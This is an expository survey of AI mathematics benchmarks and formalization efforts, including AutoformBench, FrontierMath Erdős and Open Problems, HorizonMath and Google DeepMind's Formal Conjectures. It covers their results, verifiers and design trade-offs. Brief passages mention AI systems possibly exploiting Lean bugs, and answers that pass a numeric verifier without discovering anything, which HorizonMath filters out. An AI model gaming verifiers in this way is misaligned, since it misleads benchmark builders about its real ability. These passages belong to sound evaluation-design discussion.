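Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) created *AutoformBench* to test whether agents can build missing theory. They took 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly lecture notes from MIT, on subjects from elliptic curves to high-dimensional statistics. They chose results that Mathlib doesn't cover but that are close enough to its contents for an agent to make progress. Mathematicians with Lean experience wrote the formal statements and the definitions they needed, and other experts checked their work.

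The agent receives the Lean statement and the relevant part of the source, including the informal proof. It can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib, but has no internet access. It may add any definitions and lemmas it needs, and can spend up to $200 per task. Of the 341 tasks, 230 contain one `sorry` and the other 111 contain several, with a median of five. A task counts as solved only if the agent fills every `sorry`. Comparator checks the result against a fresh copy of the statement, and a second, independently written kernel rechecks the proof.

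GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks (82%) and Claude Opus 5 solved 211 (62%). The other seven models solved between 150 and 201 (44% to 59%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180 for about $4,000, or $12 per task. Of all the tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models and 59 by none.

GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions needed a lot of supporting code. New definitions appear in 73% of them and auxiliary lemmas in 93%, and only 6% of the code is in the proofs of the target statements. The median solution has 300 lines, not counting unused code, and the longest has 2,640.

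The agents solved very few tasks when they could not run Lean. On the tasks with a single `sorry`, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 71% as an agent but only 2.6% when it had to answer in one go. On a fixed set of 72 tasks, it solved 43 or 44 with all its tools and four when it could search Mathlib but not run Lean. Removing only the specialised Mathlib search made no clear difference, because the model searched the library's files instead.

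Giving the models the source with the informal proof made little difference. In runs at lower effort settings, Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the source and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Neither difference is statistically significant, although both models consulted the source in more than 93% of the runs where they had it. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive prior knowledge of mathematics.

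The effects on particular tasks were larger than the small totals suggest. Claude Opus 5 proved the Nagell–Lutz theorem, about points of finite order on elliptic curves, only when given the textbook's sequence of lemmas. On a problem about approximating a matrix by one of lower rank, it failed when it followed the textbook but succeeded when it had to find its own argument, so a human proof can be a poor plan for a Lean proof.

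### Does missing theory matter more than mathematical field?

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on mathematical field than on a model's ability to build missing theory. Part of this conclusion has strong support, because largely the same tasks are hard for all the models, and no model has a speciality that reverses the ranking. Across all 36 pairs of models, the weaker model solved a median of just two tasks that the stronger one missed. The other eight models together solved only one task that GPT-6 Astra missed.

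This agreement doesn't mean that the field is unimportant, since a field could be hard for every model. Success does vary greatly from one source to another:

| Source | Tasks | Solved by GPT-6 Astra | Solved by the next best model | Average solve rate of all nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional statistics | 25 | 25 | 25 | 93% |
| Submodular functions | 15 | 15 | 15 | 89% |
| Stacks Project | 32 | 31 | 28 | 75% |
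| Arithmetic geometry | 26 | 20 | 16 | 53% |
| Tensor categories | 13 | 13 | 5 | 36% |
| Number theory | 24 | 18 | 8 | 28% |
| Algebraic topology | 16 | 10 | 5 | 26% |
| Elliptic curves | 27 | 11 | 7 | 23% |
| Algebraic geometry | 8 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Matrix concentration | 3 | 3 | 0 | 11% |

A task's source accounts for roughly a third of the variation in how many models solve it. Arnal and colleagues use whether a task has one `sorry` or several as a sign of difficulty, but this accounts for only about a seventh of the variation. The difference is partly due to there being 24 sources and only two `sorry` groups, though the source remains the better predictor after correcting for this.

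However, solve rates differ widely even between sources on related subjects. The average is 75% for the Stacks Project and 17% for the algebraic geometry course, which cover related material. The notes on arithmetic geometry and on elliptic curves, which have the same author and overlapping subjects, average 53% and 23%. These differences suggest that the particular theorems, and how much Mathlib already contains about them, matter more than the broad field. This fits Arnal and colleagues' explanation, although some of the sources contribute only a few tasks.

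The direct evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks. Fewer models tended to solve the tasks for which GPT-6 Astra's solution was longer (correlation −0.84). But a proof can be long because the mathematics is deep or because Mathlib lacks the background. A large share of code in auxiliary lemmas doesn't prove that theory was missing either, because good authors divide any long proof into lemmas. New definitions are a better sign of missing theory, but Arnal and colleagues don't report how success varies with the number of definitions a task needs.

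The comparison by number of `sorry`s has a similar problem. The average solve rate was 66% for tasks with one `sorry` and 33% for tasks with several. An agent has to fill every `sorry` to get credit, so the second rate would be lower even if each proof were equally hard. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each of five independent proofs has only a 59% chance of completing all five.

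Scores also depended on how long the models kept trying. In 1,327 of the 1,369 failed runs, the model gave up before spending its budget. The test rules usually made a model continue if it tried to give up before using 10% of its budget, and 39 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 180 successes came after it was made to continue. Some failures may therefore have happened because the model stopped trying, not because it couldn't build the theory.

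A better test would compare tasks from different fields that need similar amounts of new theory, and tasks from the same field that need different amounts. Without that comparison, the results show that the same tasks are hard for different models, but not how much of the difficulty comes from missing theory.

### Formalization and discovery

High scores on these benchmarks are good evidence that a system can work with known mathematics in Lean, which includes finding the relevant parts of a library, supplying what the library lacks, and completing a long proof that the kernel accepts. Reciting textbook proofs would not be enough, because textbooks omit many steps that Lean requires and often assume results that Mathlib lacks.

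The scores are much weaker evidence that a system can discover new mathematics. Even when the informal proof is withheld, the model may reproduce that argument or a similar one from its training data, so proving a known theorem is not a test of discovery. Performance on the two tasks can differ widely. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of AutoformBench, but a pre-release version resolved only 3% of the 68 Erdős conjectures, despite a higher spending limit. Both tests require Lean proofs, so weakness in Lean is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the conjectures, whereas every AutoformBench theorem has a proof that fits in a set of lecture notes.

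Proving a known theorem sometimes requires invention. In its successful run on the matrix problem, Claude Opus 5 had no textbook and had to find its own argument. Unlike a mathematician working on a conjecture, though, it could rely on the statement being true and on the standard tools of the subject being enough to prove it.

These benchmarks are arguably still valuable, because mathematicians want results formalized. The tasks in SorryDB are gaps that people left in their own projects, so a system that fills them is useful even if its proofs contain no original ideas. Formalization also exposes mistakes. While preparing AutoformBench, Arnal and colleagues found that a published formula on submodular functions lacked two factors of 1/2, and they corrected it in the Lean statement. As AI systems produce more proofs than experts can read, translating those proofs into Lean may become the most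 practical way to check them.

The largest example so far is Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof ran to 129 pages. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents the first complete computer-checked proof, which Claude wrote largely autonomously in 11 days. The formalization was major, useful work, although Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995.

Even so, a proof that passes the checker may not be what a Lean project needs. Mathlib's users build on its definitions and lemmas, so these have to be general, readable and easy to maintain. LeanEval explicitly does not assess these qualities, and Arnal and colleagues note that acceptance by the kernel doesn't show that code is fit for a shared library. After Anthropic's announcement, a mathematician with public funding to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem wrote that the new proof went well beyond what the project had promised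 to formalize, but that the project still had to make its promised contributions to Lean's shared code (quoted on the forum Hacker News by ajs1998, 2026).

AutoformBench gives each task its own workspace, so an agent that builds a theory of some object for one theorem has to build it again for the next theorem that needs it. Arnal and colleagues propose testing whether agents can recognise that several results need the same missing theory, develop it once and reuse it.

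## Open conjectures as test problems

When an AI system proves a known theorem, it may be recalling a published argument. Benchmark builders can avoid this by using conjectures that nobody has settled. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. No complete solution exists, so a model can't have memorized one.
2. A program can check a solution without an answer key.
3. Solving open problems is itself the ability that people want to measure, while solving exam problems is only indirect evidence of it.

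Each premise is largely right, but each has exceptions that affect what a score means.

### Tao's complaints about announced results

AI companies already announce solutions to open problems. These announcements show that AI can do research mathematics, but not how often it succeeds. Terence Tao makes four complaints about such evidence in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. People announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost. They don't say how much human mathematicians helped. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

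Unreported failures matter because they can hide the true cost of a result. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had produced results on ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. As Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the model had tried a hundred problems to get these ten results, the true cost per result could have been ten times as high.

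In October OpenAI disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders still can't judge how much human guidance went into the rest.

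A benchmark with a fixed list of problems and a fixed procedure resolves three of Tao's complaints. In FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 conjectures, every model attempts every problem without human help and within a published budget, and the results include the failures. This lets Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the cost of a success, roughly $10,000 per resolved conjecture for GPT-6 Astra. They also complain that announcements don't compare different models on the same problems, which a fixed benchmark does. A fixed benchmark doesn't reduce contamination, however, because that depends on the choice of problems.

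A benchmark of open problems needs a fixed procedure for attempting them as well as a fixed list. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark from Epoch AI, publishes its problems in advance but accepts solutions from anyone, however they found them. One problem asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. When a team of mathematicians using AI solved it in August 2026, one member said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first credited the solution to humans, then in September introduced a "human + AI" label and applied it to several problems. In June it had stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, so readers can see which problems remain unsolved but not how often models have tried them.

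### What a model can still recall

If a problem really is open, a model can't reproduce a complete published solution, but lists of open problems sometimes include ones whose solutions have been forgotten. A model can still use published ideas to solve an open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum, with reproduction of a known solution at one end and new combinations of known techniques towards the other. Much human research consists of such combinations, so they are a legitimate way to solve a problem.

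The difficult cases lie in between, where an overlooked paper already contains most of the solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement, which introduced a 14-problem pilot of Open Problems, stated in advance that a solution of this kind would be weaker evidence of new ability. Bloom, a member of the benchmark's editorial board, writes in the board's commentary in *About FrontierMath* that AI progress up to July 2026 had come from existing ideas, often used in unexpected ways. He cites the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The AI's counterexample applied deep results from number theory to this combinatorics problem. No model could have copied the solution, although the ideas it used were already in the literature.

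The protection against recall also ends once somebody publishes a solution. Epoch AI removes solved problems from Open Problems. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping any conjecture resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Either way the benchmark shrinks, and it probably loses its easiest problems first. A later model that is better at mathematics may therefore score lower on the remaining problems than an earlier model did on the full list.

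### Hard to find, easy to check

The second premise, that a program can grade the answers, is easiest to satisfy when the answer is a mathematical object. If the object is hard to find but easy to check, grading requires only a verifier, a program that tests whether a submitted object has the required properties.

One example concerns Latin squares. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each digit from 0 to 9 appears once in every row and every column. Two Latin squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of digits exactly once. A pair of order 3 shows the idea:

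| First square | Second square | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 0 1 2 | 00 11 22 |
| 1 2 0 | 2 0 1 | 12 20 01 |
| 2 0 1 | 1 2 0 | 21 02 10 |

Two Latin squares of order 3 are orthogonal if all nine ordered pairs of symbols appear when one is laid over the other. Nobody knows whether three Latin squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another. A program can check a proposed set of three in a fraction of a second, by going through 60 rows and columns and 300 overlaid pairs. Finding such a set by trial and error is hopeless, because there are 3,628,800 ways to fill the first row of a single square, and the three squares have 30 rows between them.

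This problem belongs to HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems that Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) present in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Ten have known solutions and serve as a calibration set. The others require an object that nobody has found, an improvement on a published record, or an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate.

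The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum effort setting, solved 13 problems (11.5%). Seven of these were in the calibration set, and the other six were among the 103 unsolved problems, a success rate of about 6%. Experts checked all six solutions. Two improve on published records and four are exact formulas. None is a previously unknown object such as a Latin square.

When the answer is a formula, much can depend on the verifier. One problem asks for an exact expression for a complicated integral whose value is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro answered Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The verifier compares such answers with a precomputed value, normally to 20 digits. GPT-5.4 Pro's answer agrees to 140 digits, which is overwhelming evidence that it is correct but does not prove it.

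A program that computed the integral numerically would agree just as well without discovering anything. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject answers that contain forbidden operations. GPT-5.4 Pro got credit for eight problems, but another 43 of its answers passed the numerical check and failed this filter. Without the filter, its score would have been about 45% instead of 7%. The score therefore depends heavily on the judgement of another AI model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can wrongly accept or reject answers.

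### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Open Problems selects its problems more carefully. Working mathematicians propose them, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews their significance. According to the FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a problem in the lowest of four tiers, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution in the highest tier, "breakthrough", would interest the median mathematician in any field.

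Each problem has its own verifier. If the problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the verifier can't check every case, so the solver submits an algorithm and the verifier runs it on selected numbers too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, but not a proof.

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first AI model to solve one of the problems, a conjecture published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. The problem was in the lowest tier, and Epoch AI removed it in July 2026 after deciding that it wasn't notable enough. Epoch AI had intended to settle each problem's significance before anyone solved it, to avoid disputes about changing the standard afterward, so this revision weakens one of the benchmark's main advantages.

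A harder problem, finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, was solved in August. Such a matrix is a 668 × 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Epoch AI provisionally credited the solution to AI, although the announcement named three people as well as Claude. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita guesses that the method combined new ideas with a very strong model, a lot of computing power and an automated search. The verifier can confirm that the matrix is correct, but not how much of the success came from mathematical insight and how much from computing power.

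Verifiers can also fail to recognise correct answers. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers were not reliable enough at recognising correct answers. One problem was to find a surface with many singular points, and the other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by letting the string pass through itself once. The knot problem had been in the "breakthrough" tier. Epoch AI tests each verifier on variants of the problem that have known solutions, but a solution to the open problem may take a form that nobody anticipated.

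### Problems that may have no solution

A verifier can confirm that an object exists but not that it doesn't. If no three Latin squares of order 10 are mutually orthogonal, the HorizonMath task is impossible, and a system that proved this would get no credit. Epoch AI estimates, from very rough guesses about each problem, that between 10% and 40% of Open Problems are unsolvable in the required form. The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026, so between 5 and 20 of them would be impossible, and nobody knows which. In September Epoch AI removed another problem because it was no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the verifier existed.

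The highest possible score is therefore unknown, and Litt remarks in the board's commentary that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". Epoch AI replies that successes are meaningful regardless. It suggests conclusions such as that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but no major ones, and doesn't publish a percentage for each model. It also excludes problems where mathematicians agree that the object probably doesn't exist. This approach is reasonable, but failures are still hard to interpret, because a model may leave a problem unsolved either because it lacks ability or because the object doesn't exist.

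One-sided checking also excludes much of the most important mathematics. Romik's example is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. A disproof could qualify for Open Problems, because a program could check a counterexample, but a proof could not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models. This kind of benchmark therefore could not have included the most famous result of AI-assisted mathematics. Leech and colleagues also count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among OpenAI's 372 results from October, and most of the others are general proofs.

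### Proving a conjecture or its negation

A formal benchmark avoids the one-sidedness by accepting a proof in either direction. For the Erdős–Straus conjecture, the task amounts to this:

```
def ErdosStraus : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1 ≤ x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧
    (4 : ℚ) / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z

theorem proof : ErdosStraus := by sorry
theorem disproof : ¬ ErdosStraus := by sorry
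```

The symbol `∀` means "for all" and `¬` means "not". The system has to replace one of the two `sorry`s. The `¬` has to come before "for all n", so that a disproof needs only one n without a solution. If it came after, a disproof would have to show that no n has a solution, which is false.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, describes an equivalent format. The solver sets a truth value in the theorem statement to true or false, then proves that the conjecture is equivalent to that value. A guess without a proof gets no credit in either format.

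Conjecture 74 in FrontierMath Erdős shows the advantage of accepting disproofs. It says that some infinite graphs need infinitely many colours even though any finite part can be made two-colourable by deleting very few edges. Erdős and two colleagues suspected it was true. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such graphs exist if the number of deleted edges has to grow slowly enough with the size of the part. This disproof counted as a success, whereas a benchmark that asked for the graphs would have set an impossible task.

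Some questions need rewriting to fit this format. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7. Adamczewski and Bloom turned the question into three conjectures, one for each value. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so it could settle three of the 68 tasks, more than the two that GPT-6 Astra resolved in the benchmark run.

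A conjecture could also be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them, which would make the task unsolvable. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this possibility, including for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem. For many problems, though, the risk is limited. The question about Latin squares can't be independent, because there are finitely many grids and checking them all would in principle settle it. Erdős–Straus can be independent only if it is true, because a finite search could confirm any counterexample. Independence is a much smaller problem than the 10–40% of unsolvable tasks in Open Problems, although nobody can give a figure for it.

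### The case against requiring Lean

Verifiers avoid some drawbacks of formal proofs. Bloom argues that they separate the ability to produce interesting mathematics from the ability to formalize it, and that formalizing an argument is often much harder than finding one that seems to work. Epoch AI gives two further reasons for not using Lean in Open Problems: some of the problems are hard to state in Lean, and Lean may contain obscure bugs that AI systems could exploit.

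The AutoformBench results and the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem have weakened the objection about formalization but not removed it. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. The rest may be harder to formalize, or OpenAI may not have finished the work. Either way, a benchmark that required Lean proofs would have given these results no credit when they appeared.

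The objection about bugs applies to verifiers too. A Lean benchmark relies on one kernel and one checking program, which many people use and test. Open Problems relies on a separate program for each problem, and HorizonMath also relies on a language model. Formal proof is better for grading general statements, while verifiers are more useful for objects that are easy to check but belong to theories that Lean doesn't yet cover.

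### Which mathematics gets tested

Open-problem benchmarks contain a lot of number theory and combinatorics. In Open Problems, this is largely because the benchmark needs checkable objects, which are common in these fields. In FrontierMath Erdős, it reflects the interests of Erdős and Bloom. Seven of its problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}, in which no two pairs have the same sum. Bloom admits that one new insight could conceivably solve all seven, though this would be surprising.

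This emphasis on numbers and graphs may make AI systems look stronger than they are in mathematics as a whole. In an early 2026 interview, Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt said that models were better in areas where they could write code to explore examples, and weaker in algebraic geometry. Models have improved a great deal since, and OpenAI's October results cover most broad areas of mathematics. Lean doesn't restrict benchmarks to numbers and graphs, so a broader list is possible. Until somebody tests models on one, success rates from the existing lists may not apply to geometry or analysis.

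Prove-or-disprove scoring also gives no credit for some valuable results. The Collatz conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1 eventually leads to 1. A proof that some benchmark conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture would explain why nobody had proved the benchmark conjecture. Adamczewski notes that mathematicians would often regard such a result as the definitive word on the problem, but the system that found it would score zero. Lean could check the implication, but the benchmark's builders would have to specify in advance which famous problems count, or ask experts to judge each case. The present rule is simpler and harder to dispute.

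### Solving problems and finding good ones

The third premise was that solving open problems is the ability people want to measure. It is closer to research than solving exam questions, but a problem can be open because it is deep or because hardly anyone has tried it. Litt said in the interview that practically every problem gets too little attention because mathematicians are so specialized, and that perhaps ten people understand the words in a typical problem statement. Litt gave M23 as an example of a hard problem that would be solved if enough people worked on it, and it was solved a few months later. Solving a neglected problem is still useful, but it shows less about a system's ability than solving one that many experts have tried and failed to solve.

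Tao's broader concern is that solved problems may become a weaker sign of other things mathematicians value, such as new techniques and better understanding, once AI companies aim directly at the number solved. In the past, these usually came together. The Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and for a substantial number of them no expert has volunteered to confirm they are correct. Lean can remove doubts about correctness, but a proof that passes the kernel may still teach mathematicians nothing if nobody understands it.

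Litt himself objects that much of mathematics consists of finding the right question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his remark that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it, and they accept that their benchmark measures only the ability to solve problems. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not answer this objection, because Riemann posed the question in 1859.

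Open problems test part of the ability that Litt describes. A benchmark supplies only the final statement, so a system that proves a hard conjecture has to find the intermediate lemmas itself, and perhaps new definitions too. But open problems don't test whether a system can choose a worthwhile problem. Litt said that convincing signs of this would be an interesting new definition or a conjecture that describes a new phenomenon. HorizonMath, Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős have no way to credit either, since each starts from a question that somebody else has chosen.

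## How the Formal Conjectures collection is built and versioned

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, which contains the Lean version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture, is an open-source repository of Lean statements to which anyone can contribute. AI developers can test their systems on all of it or on fixed samples. The collection keeps growing, so it doesn't run out of open problems the way a fixed list can as people solve them, but its maintainers have to keep old and new scores comparable while the contents change.

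### Growth and sources

Google DeepMind announced the collection on 28 May 2025. An early, undated version of Google DeepMind's *Welcome to the Formal Conjectures Documentation!* lists 174 open problems and 132 solved ones. *The Formal Conjectures repo* (Firsching, 2025), a talk by one of the maintainers, gives 448 open and 334 solved. The May and November 2026 versions of the *Formal Conjectures* paper give later counts.

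| Count | Open | Solved | Supporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, undated | 174 | 132 | 66 | 372 |
| 2025 talk | 448 | 334 | not given | not given |
| May 2026 | 1,029 | 836 | 750 | 2,615 |
| November 2026 | 1,642 | 2,923 | 2,994 | 7,559 |

The collection nearly tripled in size in six months, but the number of open statements rose by only 60%, so their share fell from 39% to 22%. More than three quarters of the additions came from Bloom's catalogue of Erdős problems and the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and most of these were solved or supporting statements.

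| Source, November 2026 | Open | Solved | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 827 | 1,943 | 654 |
| OEIS | 190 | 155 | 1,455 |
| Wikipedia | 286 | 277 | 316 |
| Research papers and preprints | 133 | 224 | 243 |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 98 | 146 | 40 |
| Written on the Wall II (graph theory) | 9 | 54 | 108 |
| Open Quantum Problems | 28 | 22 | 77 |
| MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site | 9 | 17 | 42 |
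| Other | 62 | 85 | 59 |

These are counts of Lean statements. One problem can produce several statements, such as special cases, generalizations and alternative readings of an ambiguous question, so the 827 open Erdős statements come from fewer than 827 problems.

About 62% of all statements are tagged as number theory and 31% as combinatorics. *Formal Conjectures* attributes this to the choice of famous problem lists and to gaps in Mathlib. In May the maintainers planned to broaden the range with preprints from fields such as computer science and physics. By November the number of statements in algebraic geometry had risen from 80 to 180, but quantum theory had gained only one, and the share of number theory had risen slightly.

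### From an informal problem to a Lean statement

Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* asks contributors to begin by opening an issue, a public note on the code-hosting site GitHub, with references and a precise informal statement of the problem. Someone who can't write Lean may stop there. Whoever formalizes the problem signs Google's contributor licence agreement, copies the repository and adds a file in the directory for the problem's source. The file contains a link to the source, any definitions the problem needs, and the theorem with `sorry` as its proof. Once the whole project compiles, the contributor submits a pull request, which the maintainers review before merging.

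The launch thread on the Lean community's chat site, Firsching (2025), *Discussion*, includes an example of a model's draft that was edited before submission. In June 2025 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Claude Sonnet 4 to formalize the Bateman–Horn conjecture, which predicts how often several polynomials take prime values at the same whole number. In about fifteen seconds the model wrote a nearly complete statement, which Kontorovich edited and submitted.

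Over the next few days, other mathematicians found two mistakes. The draft's formula didn't divide by the product of the polynomials' degrees, so for the single polynomial n² + 1, whose degree is 2, it predicted twice as many primes as the real conjecture does. The draft also allowed constant polynomials. The constant 7 is prime whatever n is, so the predicted frequency is wrong and the statement is false. An AI system could have disproved the draft without showing anything about the real conjecture. Kontorovich suspected a third mistake, that the polynomials might not be distinct, but then noticed that Lean's type for finite sets already excludes repetition.

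The mathematician Kevin Buzzard argued in the same thread that people have to check AI-written statements so carefully that the AI may not save any work. Kontorovich replied that editing a draft is much easier than writing one. The Bateman–Horn example supports both views, since the draft took seconds to write but several experts were needed to find its mistakes.

The maintainers also use provers to check statements. According to Firsching's talk, a statement probably contains a mistake if a system can trivially prove it or its negation. This test can't catch a mistake that turns one hard problem into another, and the maintainers still find and correct errors in merged statements.

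Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, objected in the launch thread to writing each conjecture as a theorem with a missing proof. Morrison preferred to define each proposition by name so that other theorems could assume it. Eric Wieser, one of the maintainers, replied that Lean can already extract the proposition from an unproved theorem. The collection uses theorems with missing proofs mainly because miniF2F, PutnamBench and most other benchmarks do, which lets developers connect their provers to the new collection with little extra work.

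### Labels and links to proofs

Every statement has a category label and at least one subject tag. Two examples adapted from the repository's description look like this:

```
@[category research open, AMS 11]
theorem e_plus_pi : Transcendental ℚ (rexp 1 + π) := by
  sorry

@[category research solved, AMS 11]
theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := by
  sorry
```

`AMS 11` is the American Mathematical Society's code for number theory. According to the *Formal Conjectures* repository page, "open" means the mathematical community has accepted no solution, and "solved" means experts widely accept one. Neither label depends on whether a Lean proof exists. Fermat's Last Theorem therefore counted as solved long before Anthropic formalized it, even with `sorry` in place of its proof.

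The supporting statements have their own labels. Statements labelled textbook are usually simpler results related to a research problem. Those labelled test check that a definition behaves as expected, for example by working out a known small case. Those labelled API establish basic facts about a new definition, such as that one quantity is never larger than another.

Firsching explained in the launch thread why a collection of conjectures includes solved problems. Known results test the definitions that the open problems use, because a wrong definition will often make a known theorem false. They also take little extra work to add once those definitions exist. The solved problems are also used to test autoformalization, which Firsching described as a consequence of including them rather than the reason for it.

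A separate attribute, `formal_proof`, records and links to a machine-checked proof, which may be in the repository, in another Lean project or in a different proof assistant. The repository accepts very short proofs but leaves long ones to other projects, so a complete record needs these links. In *Formalizing proof of some conjecture on modal logic* (2025), for example, the contributor SnO2WMaN reported having formalized a published proof of the Boxdot conjecture in a separate project on mathematical logic. The conjecture was already in Formal Conjectures, but SnO2WMaN didn't know how to report the proof there.

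In May 2026, 145 of the 836 solved research statements (17%) had a known formal proof, 44 of them in the repository and 101 elsewhere. For the other 83%, the maintainers knew of no formal proof that a system could copy, although it might have learned the informal one.

### Finding an answer and proving it

Some problems ask for a number or another object rather than a proof of a given claim. "What is the smallest n such that P(n)?" is an example, where P stands for any property of natural numbers. Like PutnamBench, Formal Conjectures keeps the answer separate from the theorem, in a definition of its own:

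```
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n :
    IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

`IsLeast` means that the answer belongs to the set of numbers with property P and that no member of the set is smaller. A solver has to replace both `sorry`s, the first with a value such as 42 and the second with a proof that this value is right. When the answer is known, the repository includes it in the definition, and an evaluator can hide it by restoring the first `sorry` without changing the theorem.

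The definition also fixes the type of the answer, here a natural number (`ℕ`). Without a fixed type, the choice of answer could change the meaning of the statement. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`. Replacing `sorry` with the natural number 0 would be correct, because division in the natural numbers rounds 1/2 down to 0. The rational number 1 would also be correct, because Lean would then interpret the left side as rational arithmetic.

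Lean can't check that an answer is informative. A solver asked which natural numbers have property P could answer "the set of natural numbers with property P" and prove it immediately. Similarly, if a Lean statement of the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the number of colours the plane needs, a solver could define the answer as "the number of colours the plane needs". Adamczewski and Bloom state three separate conjectures, for 5, 6 and 7 colours, which prevents this. In Formal Conjectures, a person still has to judge whether an answer that Lean accepts answers the question.

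The collection states a yes-or-no question as a theorem asserting one of the two possibilities, labelled `@[question]`, with no separate answer. A solver may prove either the statement or its negation. Earlier versions put a placeholder for "true" or "false" inside the theorem. The maintainers changed this because the present form works better with checkers such as Comparator and makes it harder to put the placeholder in the wrong place relative to "for all".

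### Definitions that Mathlib lacks

A conjecture can depend on a definition that isn't yet in Mathlib. Adding it to Mathlib means waiting for a review, then for a monthly release, and then for Formal Conjectures to adopt that release. Mathlib also prefers general definitions, while a conjecture may need only a special case.

The repository therefore has a staging directory, `FormalConjecturesForMathlib`, for definitions and basic results that may move to Mathlib later. It contains 251 files on subjects such as Latin squares, the density of sets of natural numbers, and Turing machines. In June 2025 a contributor needed a definition from algebraic number theory that Mathlib had accepted two weeks earlier, but the collection still used an older Mathlib release. Wieser said contributors could copy definitions of about ten lines into the directory instead of waiting.

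The directory lets the collection cover more mathematics, but the maintainers have to keep its code working. Shortly after the launch, Morrison noticed that AlphaProof had shortened some of the directory's proofs. The originals still worked under Lean 4.18, but the shortened versions failed, and Morrison called them the only real obstacle to the upgrade.

### Release tags and frozen subsets

Upgrades can also affect scores, because a new Mathlib release can change a definition, and with it the meaning of a conjecture, or add a theorem that makes a problem much easier. Reservoir, the Lean package index, lists 23 versions of Formal Conjectures, and the 20 most recent use Lean versions from 4.19.0 to 4.33.1. A result is therefore hard to reproduce without knowing which version of the collection the system received.

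For benchmarking, the maintainers publish snapshots with names such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0`. The first part identifies the set of problems, and the second gives the version of Lean, which also determines the version of Mathlib. The snapshot `bench-v1-lean4.29.0` contains the same statements, compiled with newer versions of Lean and Mathlib. If someone discovers a mistake in a statement, the maintainers leave existing snapshots unchanged and put the correction into `bench-v2`.

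This policy keeps scores comparable but preserves known mistakes. A system tested on `bench-v1` today may get credit for proving a statement that the maintainers have since corrected, or miss credit because a statement is impossible to prove. Testing on the corrected version avoids this, but a fair comparison would then require rerunning older systems.

Testing a system on thousands of statements is expensive, so the maintainers have also released four frozen subsets of 100 statements each.

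| Subset | Drawn from | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|
| `FC100SolvedSet1` | All statements not labelled open | Random |
| `FC100OpenSet1` | Open research problems | Random |
| `FC100SolvedSet2` | Solved research problems with no formal proof at release | Chosen by the maintainers |
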